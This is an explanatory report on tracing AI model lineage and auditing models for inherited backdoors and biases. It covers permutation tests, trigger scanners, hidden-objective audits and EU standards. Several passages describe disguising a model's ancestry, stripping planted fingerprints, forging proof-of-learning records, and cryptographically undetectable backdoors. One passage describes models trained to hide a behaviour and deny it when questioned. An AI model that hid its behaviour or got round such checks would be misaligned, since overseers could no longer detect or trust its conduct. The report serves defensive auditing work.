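When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing the traffic from Cursor's software through his own computer, where he saw a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

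Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model legitimately, through a commercial partnership with a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other measures. Composer 2.5 starts from the same weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

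A name in network traffic is only a clue, since a company can call a model anything it likes. Cursor's admission confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Finding the clue took luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Robinson also said about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Customers can't check this, because they can't download Composer 2.

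### Comparing two models' weights

Someone who has both models' weights can look for similarities that separate training runs wouldn't produce. Cisco released a free tool for this, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes the five signals that it combines into a score from 0 to 1:

- how the model's internal representations of different words relate to one another
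- how large those representations are, which partly reflects how common each word was in training
- the values in small layers that rescale numbers between the larger ones, which change little in fine-tuning
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- how closely individual weights match in corresponding layers, where independently trained models show almost no correlation

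The kit leaves the two models' vocabularies out of the score because unrelated developers often use the same one. Before reading any weights, it compares the models' designs and classifies pairs with identical specifications as related. Separate teams sometimes train the same design from scratch, so a match at this stage alone isn't reliable evidence.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. The kit missed three related pairs, for a recall of 94.6%, and wrongly matched one unrelated pair, for a precision of 98.1%. It recognised every ordinary fine-tune and compressed copy. Its errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one with layers half as wide.

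The kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models. At an error rate of one false match in 56, each search would produce two or three false matches. A single error is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and real searches may go better because Cisco's test included some deliberately confusing pairs. Still, a match from a search is only a reason to look further.

### A test based on shuffling

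A similarity score between two models doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate this without training any new models.

The test relies on the order of units inside a layer being arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so a feature in unit 7 of one model could just as well end up in unit 3,000 of another trained from scratch, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

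Suppose a tiny layer has three units with weights 5, 1 and −3, and a suspected descendant has 5.1, 0.9 and −2.8. The squared differences add up to 0.06. If we swap the first model's first two units, the total rises to 33.66, even though the model still does the same thing. The close match therefore depends on the order of the units, and two independent models would be unlikely to have their units in the same order.

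The full test shuffles the first model's units $T$ times and recomputes the similarity each time. If $s$ is the similarity measure, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two models' weights and $\pi_t$ is the $t$-th shuffle, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : s(\pi_t(\theta_1), \theta_2) \ge s(\theta_1, \theta_2)\}}{1 + T}$$

If none of 99 shuffles produces as much similarity as the original order, $p$ is 1/100, or 0.01. If the models were independent, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to produce the most similarity, so the original would come first only 1% of the time. This holds for any training data, as long as the training method treats all the units alike, as standard methods do.

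Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the same 7-billion-weight design. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. It still worked for Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) than its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. A faster version of the test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

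The test can detect that two models are related, but it can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, which limits its use for the claims assistant. If researchers reported a backdoor in the summarising model that the hobbyist merged into his own, the company could compare that model with its assistant and get a tiny $p$. But it would get a similar result if the hobbyist had never used the summarising model, because that model and the assistant would still share a base. *modelDNA* (2026) proposes a method for working out which models went into a merge, which is what the company needs to know.

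### Disguising a model's weights

A developer who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat the shuffling test by reordering the units after fine-tuning. The model's answers stay the same, but its units no longer line up with the parent's.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Many language models calculate two numbers for each unit and multiply them. The test matches the two models' units using the first number, then again using the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering the units moves both numbers together, so it doesn't affect the agreement. The result is no longer an exact probability, but it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs and was practically zero for every related pair. When the researchers replaced layers of a Llama 2 descendant, one at a time, with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job, the test still detected the relationship.

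This second test also works when the models differ in size. It identified which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

*SELF* (2025) proposes another way to compare models' weights, and reports that attempts to evade it by further training substantially damaged the model but barely changed its fingerprint. This is encouraging, but the method's developers chose the attacks, and someone else might find a way to hide a model's ancestry that does less damage.

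### Comparing answers

An outsider who can reach a model only through its API has to send prompts and study the replies. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. They send the same $T$ random prompts to a suspected parent $f$ and a suspected descendant $g$, and count how often the two models choose the same next token:

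$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f(x_j) = g(x_j)]$$

The test avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. It also measures how often $g$ agrees with control models that aren't its ancestors. It reports $f$ as a parent of $g$ only if $f$ agrees with $g$ significantly more often than every control does.

For example, suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. If it agreed with the suspected parent on only 430, the gap could easily be luck, and the test would not identify a parent.

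The test was tried on two collections totalling over 600 models. It found 80% to 90% of the true parents, and 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct. At that rate it would miss one or two of every ten descendants, even though nobody in the experiment was trying to hide a model's parent. Nikolić and colleagues did not study deliberate disguise, and they say that heavy fine-tuning could also hide a parent.

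Results from Zhu and colleagues support that warning. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but the predictions of two independently trained models were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were. The weights still revealed the relationship. Extensive retraining can therefore hide a model's parent from someone who sees only its answers well before it hides the parent from someone who has the weights.

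The choice of controls can also cause errors. Nikolić and colleagues suggest Llama-3.2-3B as one control when testing for descendants of Llama-3.2-1B. But Meta made both models from Llama 3.1-8B, so a descendant of the 1B model might agree with both about equally often, and the test would miss it.

It's unclear whether this test would have identified Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2's parent. The largest models in the experiments had 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion. Cursor's extensive retraining could also have hidden the relationship. A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), needs only text from the suspected descendant but exact next-token probabilities from the parent. It also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it.

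### Fingerprints that owners plant

A laboratory can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. If another developer's model gives the same reply to that prompt, it was probably derived from the laboratory's model. This is a backdoor with a harmless result, and like other backdoors, it may not survive further training.

*KinGuard* (2026) and *DNF* (2026) both found that fine-tuning completely erased one earlier type of planted fingerprint. Their results differ for another type, which uses rare words as the prompt. *KinGuard* reports that merging the model with another quickly erased this fingerprint, whereas *DNF* found that it survived merging fairly well and fine-tuning perfectly. Each paper proposes its own fingerprint and reports better results for it, so independent comparisons would be useful.

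Deliberate removal is a bigger problem. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) concludes that an attacker can completely bypass most existing schemes, for example by detecting the secret prompt or suppressing the reply. Planted fingerprints are therefore more useful against careless copying than against someone who expects the test.

### Repeating the training

Ancestry tests can't confirm what happened during training. A hobbyist may truthfully name his base model but leave 100 poisoned examples out of the dataset he publishes. The most direct check is to repeat his training from the same starting weights, data and settings, and compare the results. This is affordable for a small fine-tune. Repeating a laboratory's pre-training would cost as much as the original run, and the laboratory would have to hand over data it usually keeps secret.

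Even an honest repeat may not produce the same weights, because computers round their results and the order of a sum can change the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 \qquad\qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 101$$

In the first sum, the computer rounds away each 0.4 separately. In the second, it adds them together first, and their total is large enough to change the rounded result. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add them in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the number of chips and the software. Each difference is tiny, but every training step builds on the last, so the final weights can differ noticeably, and their hashes won't match.

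Engineers can usually fix the order of calculations on identical hardware and software, though this makes them somewhat slower. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results even on different types of NVIDIA chip. In their method, the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds at regular points and records the direction of rounding in close cases, so that the person checking can round the same way. They reproduced the training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab addressed a similar problem in running models, which is much simpler than training them. With random sampling switched off, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights had given 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. After the company fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers were the same.

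### Checking only part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in 2021, called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples the model saw in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and accepts the record if the result is close enough:

$$\lVert \hat\theta_{t+k} - \theta_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

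Here $\theta_{t+k}$ is the trainer's saved copy after $k$ more steps, $\hat\theta_{t+k}$ is the verifier's result, and $\delta$ is the difference the verifier allows for rounding. Repeating 10 of 1,000 intervals takes about 1% of the original training computation. Storing 1,000 copies of a model with 8 billion weights also takes 16 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

In 2022 Zhang, Liu and colleagues exploited the tolerance to forge records that passed the check, using less computation than honest training. In 2023 Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original proposal, found forgeries that took even less. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how training works. The original experiments used image classifiers, the larger of which had roughly 25 million weights.

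Partial checks are also poorly suited to finding a backdoor. If the hobbyist put his poisoned examples in 5 of the 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeated 10 intervals chosen at random, the verifier would have about a 5% chance of checking any of the five.

### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

A zero-knowledge proof would let a laboratory prove that it had followed a stated training procedure on a given dataset without revealing the data or the weights. The laboratory first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the data, which keeps the data hidden but prevents the laboratory from swapping it later, and then computes a proof that anyone can check. Forging a proof is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound.

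Proofs of training take the laboratory a long time to produce. With Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in 2024, checking a proof takes about 130 milliseconds, but producing one takes 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Proving 10,000 steps at that rate would take 104 days. Proofs are more practical for adapters, which are much smaller. A 2025 system first called zkLoRA produced them for adapter training on Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. Such a proof could cover the last stage of the claims assistant's history, but not the pre-training of its base model.

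Secure hardware adds much less overhead. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran, using a key built into the chip. In a 2024 benchmark, researchers at Phala Network found that this protection usually slowed language models by less than 7% on NVIDIA's H100 chip, and barely slowed the largest model they tested, which had 70 billion weights. They tested running a model on one chip, whereas pre-training uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over connections that also need protection.

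The verifier also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. They could then forge the signed statements, including those used to verify NVIDIA's protected chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most outsiders but not a dishonest trainer who owns it.

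| Method | Main cost | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat on a different chip | A second full training run | Language model, 117 million weights |
| Proof-of-learning | Storage, plus the intervals repeated | Image classifier, about 25 million weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | 15 minutes per step | Image classifier, 10 million weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | Extra computing for every step | Language model, 13 billion weights |
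| Secure hardware | Usually under 7% | Language model, 70 billion weights (running, not training) |

### A known parent can still be flawed

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen family. NVIDIA openly built some Nemotron models on Qwen's weights, some on Llama's and some on its own. The researchers used the Model Provenance Kit's weight signals to find each Nemotron model's 15 closest relatives among 184 models, and VAIL's comparison of output probabilities to find the closest 100 among 1,159.

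| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of closest models, by weights | Qwen share of closest models, by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own base models | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation implies. In the middle row, the weights of models built on NVIDIA's own bases are no closer to Qwen's than chance would predict, but their outputs resemble Qwen's more than expected. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance, though Chang and colleagues say that differences between the catalogues or methods could also be responsible.

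A company should be careful when a test finds that two models are independent. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's answers. Their test could therefore correctly report that a student model is independent of its teacher, although the student had copied the teacher's mistakes.

A positive result doesn't show whether a model is flawed, either. Chang and colleagues point out that lineage can show how a flaw might have reached a model, but not whether it did. A parent's identity also doesn't show whether the parent had a flaw. Cursor's customers now know that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, but they would have to test both models' behaviour to learn whether either has a backdoor. A zero-knowledge proof, like a signed training record, would confirm only which dataset the hobbyist trained on, so it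 would be valid even if that dataset contained poisoned examples.

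## Can an audit find an inherited flaw?

An audit can find many inherited biases and some backdoors, but it can't show that a model has no backdoor. A bias affects the model's output on ordinary inputs, so an auditor who tests enough inputs will probably see it. A backdoor changes the output only when the input contains a trigger that the auditor doesn't know.

### What a clean test result shows

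Suppose the claims company runs 3,000 randomly chosen claims through its assistant and finds no serious failure. If the assistant fails on a share $p$ of such claims, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out any $p$ that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 tests find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 claims of this kind. If the assistant handles a million claims a year, that still allows for almost 1,000 failures.

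The limit applies only to claims like those in the test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this won't reveal misbehaviour on rare inputs. If a trigger appears in one claim in a million, 3,000 random claims have about a 0.3% chance of including it. If the trigger is a phrase that no honest claimant would write, testing more real claims won't help.

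The auditor also can't try every phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$, strings of five tokens. At a million strings a second, testing them all would take about ten billion years.

An auditor can often activate a backdoor with only an approximate trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried parts of it. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models required more of the trigger, so guessing is still unreliable.

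### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test. In their setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier $\tilde{h}$ in place of the honest one, $h$, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every key.

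If the auditor has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see answers but can't examine the weights, the theorem covers every classifier. The trainer uses a digital signature, the same tool that laboratories use to sign model files. He treats one part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as a possible signature $s$:

$$\tilde{h}(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \text{Verify}(\text{public key}, m, s) = \text{true} \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

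In a photograph of a damaged car, the signature could be in the last digits of some pixel values, where nobody would see it. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find a photograph that activates the backdoor. Even an auditor who had seen some of the attacker's photographs couldn't make a new one that worked. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which modern cryptography also assumes.

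An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it. But they still couldn't find an input that activates it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, assuming certain computational problems are hard, that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor with white-box access, meaning the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple designs with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The trainer uses the right data and the right algorithm but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. In one design, detecting the pattern would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The proof for the other assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. Verifying that the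 trainer followed the stated procedure wouldn't expose either backdoor unless the check also covered the choice of random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their proof for an auditor who has the weights is narrower. That proof doesn't apply to language models, because they have many layers and training normally changes the weights in all of them. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that later papers have extended results of this kind to some pre-trained image models and to a class of deeper networks. But these papers all assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas most language-model backdoors in experiments come from poisoned training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would leave detectable traces.

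Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why an attacker cannot use poisoning to teach a model a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. Suppose the attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers. If this works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

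Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew, but neither was better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The result is more useful after an attack than before one, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not, and a company that has them already knows about the backdoor. A company that had caught some triggered claims could use them to train a filter for the rest. Kaneko says that getting such examples is a separate problem and that the proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor. The proof also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly.

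### Searching for an unknown trigger

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models without relying on their training data. Several research teams built detectors, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Two approaches stand out in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

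Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison, but it worked much less well on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models got larger.

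Neither approach solved the problem for large language models, whose triggers can be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. Khilar cites a competition to recover triggers from a Pythia language model, in which gradient-based methods found about 16% of them, roughly as many as a simple method that sampled sentences at random. Khilar also cites a study that used weights to detect poisoned adapters. Its detector always scored poisoned adapters higher than clean ones for models with 1.5 billion weights, but did so only 65% of the time for models with 7 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

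TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, flaws that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut. An alarm can therefore point to a real weakness without showing that anyone tampered with the model.

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own trigger. It works in three steps:

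1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often respond by reciting the examples that taught them the backdoor.
2. It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures the effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

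*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. On a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of the six models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights.

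These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 claims, zero alarms in 13 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21%. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms on a large hub. Suppose 100 of a million models have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 88 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones. Microsoft's scanner produces a ranked list of possible triggers, so a reviewer could test them and dismiss many false alarms.

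The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). Microsoft (2026) says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor, including those that owners plant as fingerprints, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

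### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and its base can examine what changed between them. Khilar's method looks for a token that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly, without running the suspect model. The raw response is misleading, because all fine-tunes of one base tend to respond to the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, Khilar found a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score $s_v$ with its average $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ across several clean fine-tunes:

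$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Suppose one token scores 20 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, so its $z$ is 0.5. Another scores 9, against an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $z$ is 10. The second token is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score.

In one test, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, and a related detection test flagged none of six clean models.

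Khilar then tried to defeat the method by penalising the model during training for any change that would raise the trigger's score. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, although their backdoors still worked every time. The method is therefore a useful check against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Nobody has yet shown that it works on models much larger than a billion weights.

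The claims company's assistant differs from the laboratory's base by a fine-tune, a merge, a compression and an adapter, so clean fine-tunes of that base might not be a fair comparison. The company would do better to test the hobbyist's model as it was before the merge, if it could still get a copy.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the change in weights to monitor a model in use. They break the change in each layer into separate directions and keep the 40 most prominent. They record how strongly ordinary inputs activate each direction, then flag any input outside the usual range. In nine experimental setups, the method caught 93% to 100% of triggered responses the first time they occurred, with false alarms on less than 1% of harmless inputs. Khilar cites a wider range, from 56% to 100%.

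The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. After $n$ inputs, the chance that the latest harmless input sets a new high or low in a given direction is $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of any false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers would have 1,280 directions, so the company would need 256,000 inputs to guarantee a rate below 1%, though the actual rate can be lower.

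This monitor can't clear a model before release, because it has to wait for a trigger. The company also has to act on the first alarm, because the monitor widens its normal range after each alarm and might let the same trigger through next time.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method works without the suspect model's true base. They train a public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to a trigger that never appears in those prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ.

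Each ranking's score is based on its top ten groups. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random order scores about 0.01 or 0.02. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 with the basic measure of difference. The method also worked on the censorship of political topics in a Qwen model, a flaw that isn't a conventional backdoor, with a score of 0.49.

An auditor would still have to read the top prompts and work out what they have in common, since even a clean model produces a ranking. The researchers also made sure the pool contained some prompts related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a company with a narrower set could miss the backdoor.

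### Looking for hidden objectives

Some audits look for a general tendency that a model conceals, such as favouring one country's interests. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only team without access to the weights and training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with AI agents as the auditors. They made 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

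Agents that could only chat with the target model succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most effective extra tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. With this tool, agents succeeded in 58.0% of audits. Tools that examined the target model's internal activity were less effective overall, partly because the agents had trouble interpreting the results.

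Every model in this test had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents describing it, but helped much less when they had used example conversations. A flaw in the hobbyist's fine-tune would probably be closer to the harder case, because he trained it on questions and answers.

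No single tool was best for every behaviour. One automated system detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. But it detected a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37, compared with 60 for chat. An auditor who uses only one method may therefore miss flaws that a generally weaker method would find.

### Auditing the product for bias

A bias audit doesn't have to find a secret input, but it does have to test the product itself, because only some biases carry over from the base model. If a benchmark shows that a base model links a dialect with dishonesty, a company whose claims assistant is built on that model has a reason to test claims in that dialect. The company still can't tell from the benchmark how many valid claims the assistant will reject.

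The company's instructions to the model and its rules for sending claims to an employee also affect the outcome. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly state in their guidance that risk in general depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, according to Help Net Security. For the insurer, the relevant test is whether the complete system makes more mistakes with some customers' claims than with others'.

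Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects 10% of valid claims from one group and 15% from another. An auditor who checks $n$ valid claims from each group can estimate the gap with a margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{n} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{n}}$$

With 100 claims from each group, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily look like random variation. The auditor needs about 700 claims from each group for a good chance of detecting it. Small groups are the hardest to protect because the insurer may not have 700 valid claims from them.

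A paired test needs fewer claims. The auditor takes 1,000 claims in standard English, rewrites each in the dialect without changing the facts, and compares the assistant's recommendations. Suppose 40 recommendations change, 32 against the dialect version and 8 in its favor. If the dialect made no difference, a split that uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 tests. But this test covers only the characteristic the auditor changed, so it wouldn't reveal, for example, a bias against customers from one district.

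The auditor also needs to know which claims are valid. If the auditor treats the insurer's past decisions as correct, an assistant that has learned a bias from them will appear accurate. To avoid this, someone has to independently reassess a sample of the old claims.

### What access each method needs

An auditor can use only the methods that their access allows.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Who could use it on the claims assistant |
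|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Permission to send inputs | The company or the insurer |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | The company |
| Khilar's comparison | Weights of the model and its base, and about five clean fine-tunes of that base | The company, if it can identify the right base |
| Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor | Weights of the model and its base, and ordinary traffic | The company, while the assistant is running |
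| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | The model's weights, a public model and harmless prompts | The company |
| The best tool in *AuditBench* | A way to send text without chat formatting | The company |
| Bias audit | The finished product, representative claims, customers' group membership and reassessed decisions | The insurer and the company together |

The company can use most of these methods because it downloaded the weights. If it had used a closed model through an API, only the provider, or an outside auditor the provider gave access to, could run the tests that need weights. Even the best *AuditBench* tool would work only if the API accepted unformatted text.

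An auditor with access to the weights doesn't necessarily have the training data, which helped some of the teams in Anthropic's experiment. The laboratory didn't publish its data, and the hobbyist may no longer have his. The insurer may not have access to the weights, but it has the claims and customer records that a bias audit needs. It could carry out that audit itself and require the company to scan the model for backdoors.

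## Which standards and laws apply to pre-trained models now?

As of December 2026, a European company that builds on a downloaded model has few legal duties to check it for inherited flaws. The most detailed requirements are in voluntary standards, which bind a company only if a law or contract refers to them. The EU rules already in force mainly require the makers of large models to document them, and many makers who publish their weights are exempt. The EU's rule on tampered models starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

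### ETSI's security baseline

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

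Under the standard, anyone who creates or adapts a model, including a private individual, is a developer, and whoever runs the finished system is a system operator. So the laboratory, the claims company and the hobbyist, who has probably never heard of the standard, are all developers. The claims company is also the system operator if it hosts the assistant.

These are its supply-chain provisions:

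| Provision | Who should follow it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-1 | Developers and operators | They "shall follow secure software supply chain processes" |
| 5.2.3-2 | Operators | They must be able to justify in writing using a model that is "not well-documented or secured" |
| 5.2.3-2.1 | Developers and operators | For such a model, they "shall have mitigating controls and undertake a risk assessment" |
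| 5.2.3-2.2 | Operators | They must share that written justification with end-users |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators | They "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using" |
| 5.2.3-4 | Operators | They must tell end-users before they update a model |

The claims company could follow all of these and still use the hobbyist's model, as long as it wrote down its reason (ETSI's example is that no other supplier exists), assessed the risk and added some controls. Most companies now do less than that, and the insurer would at least learn that the model's history is poorly documented.

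The requirement to re-run evaluations doesn't specify which ones to run or what result is good enough, so a company can meet it with tests that would miss a backdoor.

Other provisions apply to upstream developers, who must publish hashes of the model components they share and record where they got public training data. The record matters because, as ETSI notes, people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. ETSI recommends recording each web page's address and the date of collection, so that developers can check whether a reported attack reached their data.

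When a flaw is discovered later, developers must provide security updates "where possible" and notify the operators. They must also tell operators about threats they can't fix. A supplier that knows its customers can do this, but a laboratory that publishes weights on a hub doesn't know who is running fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of its model. ETSI acknowledges that some provisions for developers are less applicable to open-source models.

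EN 304 223 is a security standard and has no requirement on bias, so a company can't use it to show that its product treats people fairly.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements for the whole AI life cycle and everyone in the supply chain. Much of the standard comes from the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025), which is also voluntary.

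### ISO and NIST documents

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that the organisation has the required procedures and follows them. The standard's controls include choosing and monitoring suppliers, recording where data came from, assessing a system's effects on people and planning how to tell users about incidents.

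A certificate provides little information about a particular model, because the auditor doesn't test the weights. If the claims company's procedure for approving a base model is to read the model card and file a copy, the auditor can confirm that the company did so.

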